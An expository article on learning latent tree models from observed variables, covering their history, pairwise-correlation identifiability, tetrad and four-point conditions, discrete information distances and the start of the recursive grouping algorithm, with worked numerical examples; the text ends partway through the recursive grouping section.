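# Learning latent trees and latent hierarchies from observed variables

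## Hidden variables arranged in a tree

A latent tree model is a statistical model in which many measured quantities, called observed variables, depend on one another through latent, or hidden, variables, whose values are never in the data. The lines joining directly related variables form a tree. Biologists use such models to reconstruct evolution, social scientists to sort survey respondents into types, and computer scientists to find topics in text. Learning a latent tree means using a table of observed values to infer the hidden variables and the tree that connects them.

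Suppose we record which words from a list appear in each document of a collection. "Card" and "video" will appear together far more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, because some documents are about computer hardware and tend to contain both, not because writing one word causes a person to write the other. In *Latent Tree Analysis*, Zhang and Poon (2016) describe a model with a two-state hidden variable above the words "card", "video" and "driver". One state covers 12% of the documents, where the three words appear with probabilities 0.47, 0.32 and 0.20. In the other 88%, the probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

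Those few numbers reproduce the correlation. Averaged over both states, "card" appears in about 6.5% of documents and "video" in 5.6%. Unrelated words with these frequencies would appear together in about 0.37% of documents, but under the model "card" and "video" appear together in 1.8%, five times as many. Finding "card" in a document raises the probability of the hardware state from 12% to 87%, which raises the probability of "video" from 5.6% to 28%. Within either state, however, the words are unrelated, so if a document is already known to be about hardware, finding "card" in it doesn't change the probability of "video".

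The same model has a second hidden variable above "windows" and "dos". A third hidden variable sits above both of these, and its smaller cluster holds 24% of the documents. Zhang and Poon interpret it as a topic about computers in general. "Card" and "windows" are under different low-level variables, so they are connected only through the general topic, and their connection is weaker. Under the fitted probabilities, they occur together about 2.4 times as often as they would if they were unrelated, compared with five times for "card" and "video".

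Share prices behave in much the same way. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) fitted trees to the monthly returns of 84 large American companies from 1990 to 2007, without using a list of industries. One hidden variable had Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile below it, and another had Microsoft, Apple and IBM. The data support these groupings, but calling the first hidden variable "telecom" is a judgment the researchers made after looking at the company names.

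### Definitions

Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given a third variable $H$ if, for every value $h$,

$$P(x, y \mid h) = P(x \mid h)\,P(y \mid h).$$

A graphical model is a family of probability distributions tied to a graph. Each node stands for a variable, and each variable is conditionally independent of all the others given its neighbours. A tree is a graph in which exactly one path joins any two nodes. A leaf is a node with a single neighbour, and the other nodes are internal. A latent tree is a graphical model whose graph is a tree with some latent nodes. Because only one path joins any two nodes, fixing the value of any node between them makes them independent.

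Most work puts the observed variables at the leaves and the latent ones at internal nodes. Choi and colleagues also allow observed variables at internal nodes. Zwiernik (2017), in *Latent tree models*, points out that this adds no new distributions in the standard Gaussian and discrete cases, because one can replace an observed internal node with a hidden variable and attach an observed leaf that always has the hidden variable's value.

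Suppose the tree has $M$ nodes in all, $p$ of them observed. Its joint distribution factorizes over nodes and edges:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_M)=\prod_{v} P(x_v)\;\prod_{uv} R_{uv},\qquad R_{uv}=\frac{P(x_u,x_v)}{P(x_u)\,P(x_v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all nodes and $uv$ over all edges. The first product would be the whole distribution if the variables were independent. Each edge then contributes a correction $R_{uv}$, greater than one for pairs of values that occur together more often than chance and less than one for pairs that occur together less often. For the path from "card" through the hardware variable $h$ to "video", the formula reduces to $P(h)\,P(\text{card}\mid h)\,P(\text{video}\mid h)$, which is the calculation above. The distribution of the observed variables follows by summing over all values of the hidden ones.

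That sum hides the tree because, in general, no observed leaf separates any of the others, so a graph over the leaves alone would need an edge between every pair. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1986) compares the number of parameters needed with and without a hidden variable. An arbitrary distribution over $p$ binary variables requires $2^p-1$ parameters, while a model with one binary hidden variable connected to all of them requires $2p+1$. For twenty variables, that is 1,048,575 against 41. Trees with more hidden variables need only slightly more, since each extra binary node adds two parameters.

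The distribution can be written equivalently using a directed tree. Any node can be the root, and every edge points away from it. The joint distribution is then the root's distribution multiplied by the conditional distribution of each other node given its parent. Every choice of root gives the same set of distributions, so data cannot determine which way the edges point, as Zhang and Poon note.

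An undirected latent tree has no top. Researchers once called these models "hierarchical latent class models", but they dropped the name because the model does not inherently reveal a hierarchy (Mourad, Sinoquet and colleagues, *A Survey on Latent Tree Models and Applications*, 2014). The tree does determine how far each hidden variable is from the data. In a tree of topics and words, for example, a general computer topic might be two edges from the nearest word, and a hardware topic only one. The effective depth of a tree is the largest number of edges between any hidden node and its nearest observed node.

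A latent hierarchy is a layered graph of latent variables above the observed ones in which, unlike in a tree, a variable may have several parents. Choi and colleagues note that "program" occurs in newsgroup posts in both "space program" and "computer program". A latent hierarchy can place the word under both topics, whereas a tree with words at its leaves allows it only one parent. But because several paths in a hierarchy may join the same two variables, a single node need not separate them, and the factorization above fails. Researchers who study natural abstractions conjecture that different learners facing the same world arrive at the same high-level concepts and that these concepts nest. They care about both latent trees and latent hierarchies because a hierarchy recovered from data alone would be a concrete case to check the conjecture against.

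### Three tasks

Choi and colleagues divide the learning problem into three tasks: finding how many hidden variables there are, finding how they connect to each other and to the observed variables, and estimating the parameters, which are the probabilities or correlations that quantify each connection. In the text example, these tasks amount to deciding that there is a hardware topic, deciding that "driver" belongs under it, and arriving at the figure 0.20.

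Zhang and Poon add a fourth item for discrete data, the number of states of each hidden variable, which is not independent of the others. A single hidden variable with $2^p$ states, one for each combination of values of $p$ binary observed variables, can reproduce any distribution over those variables when joined to all of them, even if the data came from a tree with fifty hidden variables. The number of hidden variables is therefore not well defined unless their states are limited. Choi and colleagues limit them by giving every variable in the tree, observed or hidden, the same set of possible values.

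The example also shows why a good fit is weak evidence about the graph. Structure recovery means getting the graph right, which is separate from estimating the parameters or matching the distribution of the observed variables. It may not matter to someone who only wants predictions, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know which concepts lie behind the data.

Zwiernik also lists the task of inferring the values of the hidden variables for a particular case once the whole model is known, such as whether a document is about hardware, given its words. This is the easy part in a tree. Mourad and colleagues observe that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of edges, which is a large part of the appeal of trees.

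### Familiar models that are latent trees

The simplest latent tree is a star, in which one hidden variable is connected to every observed variable. If the variables are discrete, the star is a latent class model, which social scientists and medical researchers use to divide people into types. If they are jointly Gaussian, it is a factor analysis model with a single factor.

A latent class model assumes that the observed variables are independent within each class, which is often false. Zhang and Poon give an example with 27 symptoms recorded in patients with a form of cognitive impairment. Two of the symptoms, constipation and weakness in defecation, are obviously related, so there is little reason to expect them to be independent among patients of the same class. A latent tree can place another hidden variable between these two symptoms and the class variable. The two can then remain correlated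 within a class, and the class variable no longer has to account for all the correlation among the 27 symptoms.

Hidden Markov models are latent trees too. Each observation in a sequence depends on a hidden state, and each hidden state depends on the one before it, so the hidden states form a chain with one observed leaf attached to each. Zwiernik calls this shape a caterpillar. Usually the same transition probabilities apply at every step, which makes the hidden Markov model a restricted latent tree model. Every hidden state has an observed neighbour, so the effective depth is one however long the chain is.

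In an evolutionary tree, the leaves are living species and the internal nodes are their ancestors. The data are aligned DNA sequences, and biologists commonly treat each position in the alignment as an independent sample. Thus $p$ is the number of species, $N$ is the length of the aligned sequences, and each variable has $K=4$ states, one for each DNA letter. Linguists build similar trees with modern languages at the leaves. In both cases the root represents the common ancestor, but the general model gives no way to locate it from the data at the leaves. Locating it requires additional information, such as further assumptions about how evolution proceeds.

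### Origins up to 1988

The statistical line of work began in psychology with Charles Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904). Spearman correlated children's school performance with their ability to tell musical tones apart, and attributed the correlations to one common function behind all of these abilities. He used the word "hierarchy" for a ranking of school subjects by strength of correlation, but another calculation in the paper is closer to a hierarchy in the present sense. Two Latin exercises correlated at 0.66 and two French ones at 0.71, while the Latin exercises correlated with the French at 0.59 on average. Dividing 0.59 by the geometric mean of the other two figures gives 0.86, which Spearman took as the correlation between what the Latin exercises had in common and what the French ones had in common. In today's terms, this is a latent tree with four leaves and two hidden variables,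 one per language, and 0.86 is the edge correlation between them. The figures come from a single preparatory school, so the method is of more interest than the finding.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld extended the idea to categorical answers. An encyclopedia article, *Latent Structure*, dates his term "latent structure model" to 1950, though it also lists earlier models relating categorical data to unobserved variables, going back to Cournot in 1838. As Agresti (2013) describes it, Lazarsfeld's latent class model treats a table of counts as a mixture of unseen tables, with the answers independent within each one. The model drew more attention after Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry published a textbook in 1968.

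Biologists were the first to work with larger trees, where some variables had to be hidden because DNA can't be collected from most extinct ancestors. According to Zwiernik, early evolutionary trees relied on bodily traits such as size, and probabilistic models with a fixed set of states, such as the four DNA letters, followed about half a century ago. Researchers developed methods for building a tree from comparisons between species through the 1970s and 1980s. The best known, the neighbor-joining method of Saitou and Nei, appeared in 1987, and Mourad and colleagues still described it as very popular in 2014. Choi and colleagues point out that most of this work assumes that only the leaves are observed and that all hidden nodes apart from the root have the same number of neighbours. This assumption suits species that split in two but is less natural for words or share prices.

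Pearl came to the problem from artificial intelligence, with a theory about why people believe in causes. If you ask several strangers for the time, their answers will agree. People explain this by positing a standard time that each person's watch follows, rather than by describing a complicated relation among all the answers. Doctors do the same when they posit a disease behind a group of symptoms. For Pearl, such hidden causes are auxiliary variables that people introduce because they make the observed variables conditionally independent, which makes reasoning fast. In his view, people construct conditional independence rather than wait for nature to happen to provide it.

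Pearl proved in *Learning Hidden Causes from Empirical Data*, a 1985 conference paper, and in a longer 1986 article that data can determine the hidden causes under certain conditions. If all variables are binary and a tree generates the data, the correlations between pairs of leaves determine the shape of the tree, and a procedure taking on the order of $p \log p$ steps recovers it. The proof builds on the solution for three observed variables and one hidden variable, which Pearl credited to Lazarsfeld. *Structuring Causal Tree Models with Continuous Variables*, from 1987, extended the result to jointly normal variables, under less restrictive conditions. Pearl's 1988 textbook included the conditions under which a tree contains no superfluous hidden variable.

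Pearl acknowledged that this was far from a practical method. The procedure needs the exact correlations, but real data supply only estimates. It decides where to attach each leaf by checking whether certain products of correlations are equal, and products of estimated correlations are almost never exactly equal. Accepting the nearest match instead made the result very sensitive to small errors, because the procedure could not undo an early mistake.

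## What pairwise correlations reveal about a hidden tree

Pearl's procedure was fragile because real data supply only estimates. With an unlimited sample, we would know the exact distribution of the observed variables. A feature of the model is identifiable if this distribution determines it uniquely, apart from relabelling such as swapping the names of two hidden variables. For Gaussian variables, the correlations between pairs of leaves identify the tree and, up to sign, the strength of every edge. For discrete variables, the distributions of pairs still identify the tree but usually not all of its probabilities. Both results assume that the tree has no superfluous hidden variables, and the discrete result also requires a limit on the number of hidden states.

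A tree with four leaves illustrates this. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are connected to a hidden variable $h$, with edge correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. $X_3$ and $X_4$ are connected to a second hidden variable $g$, with edge correlations of 0.9 and 0.6. The correlation between $h$ and $g$ is 0.5. All six variables are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. We can fix the variances of $h$ and $g$ because they don't affect the distribution of the leaves. The analyst observes only the four leaves and doesn't know which of them are connected to the same hidden variable.

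### Correlations multiply along a path

Start with $X_1$ and $X_2$. Given $h$ they are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. For standardized Gaussian variables, the average of $X_1$ given $h$ is $0.8h$, and that of $X_2$ is $0.7h$. Averaging over $h$ gives

$$r_{12}=E\big[E[X_1\mid h]\;E[X_2\mid h]\big]=0.8\times 0.7\times E[h^2]=0.56.$$

The path from $X_1$ to $X_3$ is longer, but the same step works twice. Because $h$ separates $X_1$ from $g$, those two have a correlation of $0.8\times 0.5=0.4$. Because $g$ separates $X_1$ from $X_3$, their correlation is $0.4\times 0.9=0.36$. Repeating the step along any path gives the general rule

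$$r_{ij}=\prod_{uv\,\in\,\text{path}(i,j)}\rho_{uv},$$

where $\rho_{uv}$ is the correlation on the edge between $u$ and $v$.

| Pair | Edge correlations on the path | Correlation | $-\log$ of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| $X_1, X_3$ | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.360 | 1.022 |
| $X_1, X_4$ | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.240 | 1.427 |
| $X_2, X_3$ | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.315 | 1.155 |
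| $X_2, X_4$ | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.210 | 1.561 |
| $X_3, X_4$ | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.540 | 0.616 |

The derivation uses the Gaussian assumption only to make each conditional average a linear function of the neighbouring variable. For binary variables the conditional average is always linear, as Zwiernik points out, because a straight line fits any two points. *The correlation space of Gaussian latent tree models* (Shiers, Zwiernik and colleagues, 2015) extends the rule to any tree in which each variable is a multiple of its parent plus independent noise of finite variance. The rule can fail when relationships are curved. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ both equal $h^2$ plus noise, they correlate with each other, but the rule gives a correlation of zero because neither correlates with $h$.

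### Which leaves belong together

Four leaves can form two pairs in three ways. For each way, multiply the correlations within the two pairs:

$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=0.3024,\qquad r_{13}\,r_{24}=0.0756,\qquad r_{14}\,r_{23}=0.0756.$$

The correct pairing gives the largest product, and the two wrong ones give equal products. To see why, count edges. All three products contain each of the four leaf edges exactly once. The paths from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and from $X_3$ to $X_4$ avoid the middle edge, but a wrong pairing has two paths that both cross it. Hence

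$$r_{13}\,r_{24}=r_{14}\,r_{23}=\rho_{hg}^2\;r_{12}\,r_{34}.$$

The ratio $0.0756/0.3024$ is 0.25, the square of the correlation between $h$ and $g$. This gives the strength of their correlation even though neither variable is observed.

The simpler method of pairing the leaves with the highest correlations works in this example, but it can fail when some leaves measure their hidden variables better than others. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_3$ are good measurements, with edge correlations of 0.9, $X_2$ and $X_4$ are poor ones, at 0.2, and $h$ and $g$ correlate at 0.8. Then $X_1$ and $X_3$ have the highest correlation of any pair, 0.648, although they are attached to different hidden variables. $X_1$ and $X_2$, which share one, correlate at only 0.18. The product of correlations is still largest for the correct pairing, at 0.0324, compared with 0.0207 for each of the others. Every product contains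 each leaf edge's correlation once, so the quality of the individual measurements cancels out when the products are compared.

The first equality, $r_{13}r_{24}=r_{14}r_{23}$, is the tetrad constraint. Leung and Drton (2018), in *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models*, write it as a determinant that equals zero. The correlations of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with $X_3$ and $X_4$ form a two-by-two table with rows (0.36, 0.24) and (0.315, 0.21). The second row is 0.875 times the first, so the determinant is zero. The rows are proportional because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated with $X_3$ and $X_4$ only through a single variable. With more separating variables, the constraint becomes a limit on the rank of a larger table.

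Each pairing of the four leaves has its own equality, and *Structuring Causal Tree Models with Continuous Variables* uses these equalities to tell the pairings apart. If all three products are equal, the leaves form a star. The tree in the example approaches a star as the correlation between $h$ and $g$ rises to one. At that limit, the ratio is also one and the pairings can't be distinguished.

Looking for the largest product tolerates estimation error better than looking for an equality. If $r_{13}$ were estimated as 0.40 instead of 0.36 and the other correlations were exact, the two small products would be 0.084 and 0.0756. They would no longer be equal, but 0.3024 would still be the largest product by a wide margin. That margin shrinks as the hidden variables $h$ and $g$ become more alike, so estimation is hardest when they are nearly the same.

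### From products to distances

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The information distance between two Gaussian variables is

$$d_{ij}=-\log|r_{ij}|.$$

It is zero for perfectly correlated variables and grows without limit as the correlation approaches zero. Since correlations multiply along a path, information distances add:

$$d_{ij}=\sum_{uv\,\in\,\text{path}(i,j)}d_{uv}.$$

Each edge now has a length, and the distance between two leaves is the total length of the edges on the path between them. The middle edge of the example has length $-\log 0.5=0.693$. The distances in the last column of the table give $d_{12}+d_{34}=1.196$, while $d_{13}+d_{24}$ and $d_{14}+d_{23}$ are both 2.582. The difference is 1.386, twice the length of the middle edge, because both paths in each larger sum cross that edge and neither path in the smaller sum does.

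Peter Buneman proved in 1974 that this pattern characterizes distances on a tree. His four-point condition requires that, for every four points, allowing repeats, two of the three sums are equal and the third is no larger. If the distances meet this condition, some tree with non-negative edge lengths produces them. Shiers and colleagues present this theorem alongside its version for correlations, in which two of the three products are equal and the third is no smaller.

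The two versions are equivalent. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides of $r_{13}r_{24}=r_{14}r_{23}$ gives $d_{13}+d_{24}=d_{14}+d_{23}$, and the minus sign reverses the inequality. An algorithm designed for evolutionary trees can therefore work on Gaussian data once the correlations are converted to distances in this way. Psychologists arrived at the equality by studying mental tests, and biologists by studying distances between species.

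The distance definition uses absolute values, so distances don't capture a further condition that trees impose on the signs of correlations. For any three leaves, the product of the three pairwise correlations can't be negative. The three paths between the leaves meet at one node and together cover each edge twice, so every negative sign appears twice in the product and cancels. Three variables can all have pairwise correlations of −0.3, but the product of those correlations is −0.027, so no latent tree of this kind can produce them.

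A tree also constrains the magnitudes of the correlations. For any three leaves, each correlation must be at least as large, in absolute value, as the product of the other two. Suppose $r_{13}=r_{23}=0.6$ and $r_{12}=0.2$. If a single hidden variable were behind all three, its squared correlation with $X_3$ would have to be $0.6\times 0.6/0.2=1.8$, which is impossible because a squared correlation cannot exceed 1. Shiers and colleagues calculate that only about 20% of all three-by-three correlation matrices, measured by volume, satisfy these conditions. An analyst can therefore rule out a tree using as few as three observed variables, before fitting any model.

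The restriction is much tighter with more variables. A tree with $p$ leaves has at most $2p-3$ edges if every internal node is hidden and has at least three neighbours. The 84 companies in Choi and colleagues' stock data have 3,486 pairwise correlations, and such a tree would have to generate them all from at most 165 edge correlations.

### From four leaves to the whole tree

Pearl's uniqueness proof uses the fact that any three leaves have exactly one centre, the node that lies on all the paths between them. In the example, the centre of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ is $h$. Solving the three product equations for the edge from $X_1$ gives

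$$\rho_{1h}^2=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}=\frac{0.56\times 0.36}{0.315}=0.64,$$

so the edge correlation is 0.8. Replacing $X_3$ with $X_4$ gives 0.64 again, because $h$ is also the centre of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$. Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling $r_{12}$ gives the tetrad constraint, which is how Pearl derived it. The triple $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ gives a different answer, $0.36\times 0.24/0.54=0.16$. Its centre must therefore be another node, whose correlation with $X_1$ is 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives 0.5 for the edge between the two centres.

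Suppose a fifth leaf, $X_5$, correlates with $X_1$ to $X_4$ at 0.48, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.18. Among $X_1$, $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, the largest product is $r_{15}r_{34}=0.2592$, and the other two are both 0.0648, so $X_5$ is on the same side as $X_1$. Among $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_5$, all three products are 0.1512. These four leaves therefore form a star, so $X_5$ must hang directly from $h$, with an edge correlation of 0.6. If $X_5$ had paired with $X_3$ in this second test, it would have hung from a new hidden variable between $h$ and $g$. Each new leaf has only one position consistent with all the pairings, so the pairings together determine the tree.

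Choi and colleagues state the result as it appears in Pearl's 1988 textbook. Every distribution from a latent tree has a minimal latent tree, which is unique up to renaming the variables or their values. For Gaussian and binary variables, the exact distribution of the observed variables is enough to recover this whole model. The distributions of pairs of observed variables are enough to recover the graph.

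The observed correlations do not fully determine the signs of the edge correlations. Replacing a hidden variable $h$ with $-h$ reverses the sign of the correlation on every edge that meets at $h$. Every path between leaves that passes through $h$ uses two of these edges, so the observed correlations stay the same. A recovered variable could therefore equally represent "interest in sport" or "lack of interest in sport".

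Uniqueness also holds only among trees. Four Gaussian variables with the correlations in the example could influence one another directly, with no hidden variables, since a graph with an edge between every pair of leaves can produce any correlation matrix. The hidden tree produces the same correlations with five parameters instead of six, and it explains the tetrad constraint, which would be a coincidence in the fully connected graph. This simplicity is a reason to prefer the tree, and a stronger one when hundreds of such equalities hold together, but it does not prove that $h$ exists.

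*Algebraic geometry of Gaussian Bayesian networks* (2007) proves that tetrad constraints are enough to distinguish the covariance matrices of different hidden trees, but notes that some pairs of more general graphs with hidden nodes satisfy exactly the same tetrad constraints and still allow different sets of covariance matrices.

### Excluding superfluous hidden variables

A minimal latent tree is one from which no hidden node can be removed without changing the distribution of the observed variables. Pearl gave two conditions that guarantee this:

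1. Every hidden variable has at least three neighbours.
2. No two variables joined by an edge are perfectly dependent or independent.

Without the first condition, a tree could contain hidden variables that have no effect on the observed distribution. For example, a new variable $k$ on the edge between $h$ and $g$ leaves every observed correlation unchanged if its correlations with them are 0.625 and 0.8, because $0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$, the original correlation between $h$ and $g$. Swapping the two values would also work, as would adding ten variables in a row, provided that the correlations along the path from $h$ to $g$ multiply to 0.5. *Robust estimation of tree structured models* (2021) gives the simplest discrete case. Two observed variables joined by an edge have the same possible distributions as two observed variables with a hidden one between them, if all three have the same number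 of states. A hidden variable with only one neighbour also has no effect, since summing over its values removes it from the model.

$h$ is detectable because it has a third neighbour. The correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$, 0.56, is the product of their edge correlations, and many pairs of numbers have that product. Their correlations with a third leaf beyond $h$ separate the two factors.

The second condition excludes two different failures. Under perfect dependence, different trees can have the same observed distribution. For example, take a star with four leaves and split its centre into two connected hidden variables that always have the same value. We can attach $X_1$ and $X_2$ to the first copy and $X_3$ and $X_4$ to the second, or pair the leaves in either of the other two ways. All three trees have the same observed distribution, even though every hidden variable has three neighbours.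 *Spectral Methods for Learning Multivariate Latent Tree Structure* (Anandkumar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2011) resolves this by merging the two copies, which restores the star.

Correlations can also reveal that an observed variable lies inside the tree. If the edge correlation between $X_1$ and $h$ were one instead of 0.8, $h$ would simply be $X_1$, and the minimal tree would have $X_1$ in place of $h$. The correlations would become $r_{12}=0.7$, $r_{13}=0.45$ and $r_{23}=0.315$, with the last equal to the product of the first two. Leung and Drton use this three-variable equality, along with the tetrads, to characterize Gaussian trees whose observed variables need not be leaves.

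If the correlation between $h$ and $g$ is zero, all four correlations across the middle edge vanish, and the tree splits into two unconnected parts. The analyst can still see that $X_1$ belongs with $X_2$ and $X_3$ with $X_4$. But no variable outside the first pair now correlates with it, so correlations with $h$ of 0.8 for $X_1$ and 0.7 for $X_2$ fit no better than 0.7 and 0.8, or 0.56 and 1. A direct edge between $X_1$ and $X_2$ fits equally well, so there is no longer any evidence for $h$.

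A zero correlation can also rule out a tree. Zwiernik notes that in a Gaussian tree, if $X_1$ correlates with $X_2$ and $X_2$ with $X_3$, then $X_1$ must correlate with $X_3$, because every edge between them has a nonzero correlation. If $X_2$ is the sum of two independent variables, $X_1$ and $X_3$, with equal variance, it correlates with both at 0.71, but they don't correlate with each other. A latent tree therefore can't represent a variable with two independent causes, though a latent hierarchy easily can.

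In terms of distance, the second condition is that every edge has a positive, finite length. Choi and colleagues use this form, with fixed lower and upper bounds on the lengths.

### Limiting the number of hidden states

These conditions are not enough if a discrete hidden variable may have any number of states, since one with $2^p$ states can reproduce any distribution over $p$ binary variables. Half as many states are enough if there is one for each combination of the first $p-1$ variables and the last variable can vary within each state. Montúfar (2010), in *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces*, proved that no smaller number is enough for every distribution. For ten binary variables, reproducing every distribution therefore requires 512 states. A model with 94 states already has more parameters than an arbitrary distribution over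 those variables, 1,033 against 1,023, but it still cannot reproduce some distributions.

A star can reproduce the distribution of a small tree if its hidden variable has a few extra states. If all six variables in the four-leaf tree are binary, $h$ and $g$ can be combined into one hidden variable with four states, one for each combination of their values. The leaves are independent given this variable, so a star with this hidden variable produces exactly the same distribution as the tree. The star also satisfies both of Pearl's conditions. The two models therefore can't be distinguished from the distribution alone, although a preference for small models would favour the tree, which has 11 parameters, over the star, which has 19.

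Researchers who allow the number of hidden states to vary usually set an upper limit on it. According to Mourad and colleagues, if a model has no redundant states, each hidden variable has at most as many states as the product of its neighbours' state counts divided by the largest of those counts. For the star with four binary leaves, the limit is eight. The four-state variable is below this limit, so the limit excludes only some redundant models. Zwiernik notes that no one has found a general condition that excludes all redundant models and no others.

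Giving every variable the same number of states, $K$, solves the problem, because Pearl's two conditions are then necessary and sufficient for a model to have no redundancy. The assumption is natural for DNA, where an ancestor's sequence uses the same four letters as its descendants'. It is harder to defend for a hidden topic, which need not have two states just because each word is either present or absent.

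### Why the tree has no direction

Any node can be the root because an arrow can point either way without changing the joint distribution. For the edge between $h$ and $g$,

$$P(h)\,P(g\mid h)=P(h,g)=P(g)\,P(h\mid g).$$

Moving the root to a neighbouring node reverses only the edge between the old and new roots, so repeated moves can take the root to any of the six nodes in the four-leaf tree.

A biologist would probably put the root between $h$ and $g$, as the common ancestor of both groups. That ancestor has only two neighbours, so it violates the first condition. To place it, biologists can add an outgroup, a species they already know is more distantly related than all the others.

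When the hidden variables represent concepts, the tree therefore does not show which of two is more general. In the example, rooting the tree at $g$ makes $h$ a subtopic of $g$, and rooting it at $h$ reverses the relation. The data do determine which variables lie between which others, but any claim about higher and lower levels needs information beyond this.

### Discrete variables

Correlation is not suitable for variables such as DNA letters, whose states have no numerical order. The discrete information distance uses a determinant instead. Let $J_{ij}$ be the $K\times K$ table of joint probabilities of $X_i$ and $X_j$, and let $M_i$ be the diagonal matrix of the probabilities of $X_i$ alone. Then

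$$d_{ij}=-\log\frac{|\det J_{ij}|}{\sqrt{\det M_i\,\det M_j}}.$$

This distance adds up along paths too. If a variable $k$ separates $i$ from $j$, conditional independence means that

$$P(x_i,x_j)=\sum_{x_k}\frac{P(x_i,x_k)\,P(x_k,x_j)}{P(x_k)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad J_{ij}=J_{ik}\,M_k^{-1}J_{kj}.$$

The determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. Dividing both sides by $\sqrt{\det M_i\det M_j}$ therefore gives the fraction for $i$ and $j$ as the product of the fraction for $i$ and $k$ and the fraction for $k$ and $j$. Taking minus the logarithm gives $d_{ij}=d_{ik}+d_{kj}$. The four-point condition then follows as before, and it implies that the tree is unique. For binary variables, $\det J_{ij}$ is the covariance and $\det M_i$ is the variance, so the fraction is the absolute correlation.

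The derivation requires square tables, which is another reason to give every variable the same number of states. Anandkumar and colleagues relax this requirement for the leaves by replacing determinants with products of the largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. Their version also covers trees whose nodes are vectors. For four leaves, the ratio of products again equals a generalized squared correlation between $h$ and $g$.

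With three or more states, the second minimality condition must be stricter. Suppose a hidden variable has three states, and a neighbour's distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) given either of the first two and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) given the third. The variables are dependent, but two rows of the conditional probability table are identical, so its determinant is zero and the distance is infinite. Zwiernik uses this kind of case to show that a zero determinant is a weaker condition than independence. Methods based on this distance therefore have to exclude such edges as well as edges between independent variables.

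The determinant also reduces a whole table to one number. The table of conditional probabilities for one DNA site given its neighbour has 12 free values, and a single edge length can't determine them all. The edge length is enough when every variable is uniform over its $K$ states and each possible change of state along an edge has the same probability $\theta$. Choi and colleagues show that the length is then $-(K-1)\log(1-K\theta)$, which determines $\theta$.

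Choosing a different distance does not solve this problem in general, because even the full distributions of all pairs may not determine the parameters. For example, two models can each have three binary leaves under one binary hidden variable. In the first, the hidden variable is 1 half the time, and each leaf is 1 with probability 0.7 when the hidden variable is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0. In the second, the hidden variable is 1 a fifth of the time, and the leaf probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4. In both models, each leaf is 1 half the time and each pair of leaves has a covariance of 0.04, so every pairwise distribution is the same.

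The two models differ in how often all three leaves are 1, which is 18.5% of the time in the first and 19.7% in the second. Pairwise correlations determine the shape of the star and its edge correlations, which are 0.4 in both models, but not whether the hidden variable splits the population in half or into one fifth and four fifths. The joint distributions of triples determine the split for all but exceptional parameter values, and spectral and tensor methods use these distributions to estimate the parameters.

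## Recursive grouping

Exact pairwise distances determine the tree, and one way to find it is to test every set of four leaves. For the 84 companies in the stock data, that would take almost two million tests. With estimated distances, some of the results would also contradict each other. Finding the tree that agrees with as many of them as possible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

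Recursive grouping, an algorithm that Choi and colleagues introduced, avoids this by looking for variables that share a neighbour. It adds a hidden variable above them where necessary and then treats it as if it were observed. Repeating this builds the tree from the leaves inward. *Learning latent tree models with small query complexity* (Devroye, Lugosi and Zwiernik, 2026) reviews recent machine-learning methods, most of which build on the same idea.

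### The sibling test

For each pair of variables $i$ and $j$ and each third variable $k$, the algorithm computes

$$\Phi_{ijk}=d_{ik}-d_{jk},$$

which is how much farther $k$ is from $i$ than from $j$. To see what this reveals, start at $k$ and walk towards the path that joins $i$ and $j$. You reach that path at a single node, where $k$ branches off. Let $t$ be the distance from $i$ to this node. The stretch between $k$ and the node is part of both distances, so it cancels:

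$$\Phi_{ijk}=t-(d_{ij}-t)=2t-d_{ij}.$$

The difference therefore depends only on where $k$ branches off. It equals $-d_{ij}$ if $k$ branches off at $i$ and $d_{ij}$ if it branches off at $j$.

If $i$ and $j$ are leaves with the same neighbour, which Choi and colleagues call siblings, their paths to every other variable $k$ pass through that neighbour. The difference $d_{ik} - d_{jk}$ is then the same for every $k$, and it lies strictly between $-d_{ij}$ and $d_{ij}$ because both edges have positive length. If $i$ is a leaf whose neighbour is the observed variable $j$, its path to every other variable passes through $j$, so the difference is always $d_{ij}$. A constant difference of $-d_{ij}$ means that $j$ is the leaf and $i$ is its parent.

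In every other case the difference varies. For instance, if two leaves are attached to different hidden variables, each of those hidden variables has a third neighbour, and at least one observed variable lies in that direction. Some observed variables therefore branch off the path between the leaves at one hidden variable and some at the other.

In the running example, each pair of leaves leaves two others to serve as $k$:

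| Pair | Difference for each $k$ | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1, X_2$ | −0.134 ($X_3$), −0.134 ($X_4$) | siblings |
| $X_3, X_4$ | −0.405 ($X_1$), −0.405 ($X_2$) | siblings |
| $X_1, X_3$ | −0.575 ($X_2$), 0.811 ($X_4$) | neither |
| $X_1, X_4$ | −0.981 ($X_2$), 0.405 ($X_3$) | neither |
| $X_2, X_3$ | −0.442 ($X_1$), 0.944 ($X_4$) | neither |
| $X_2, X_4$ | −0.847 ($X_1$), 0.539 ($X_3$) | neither |

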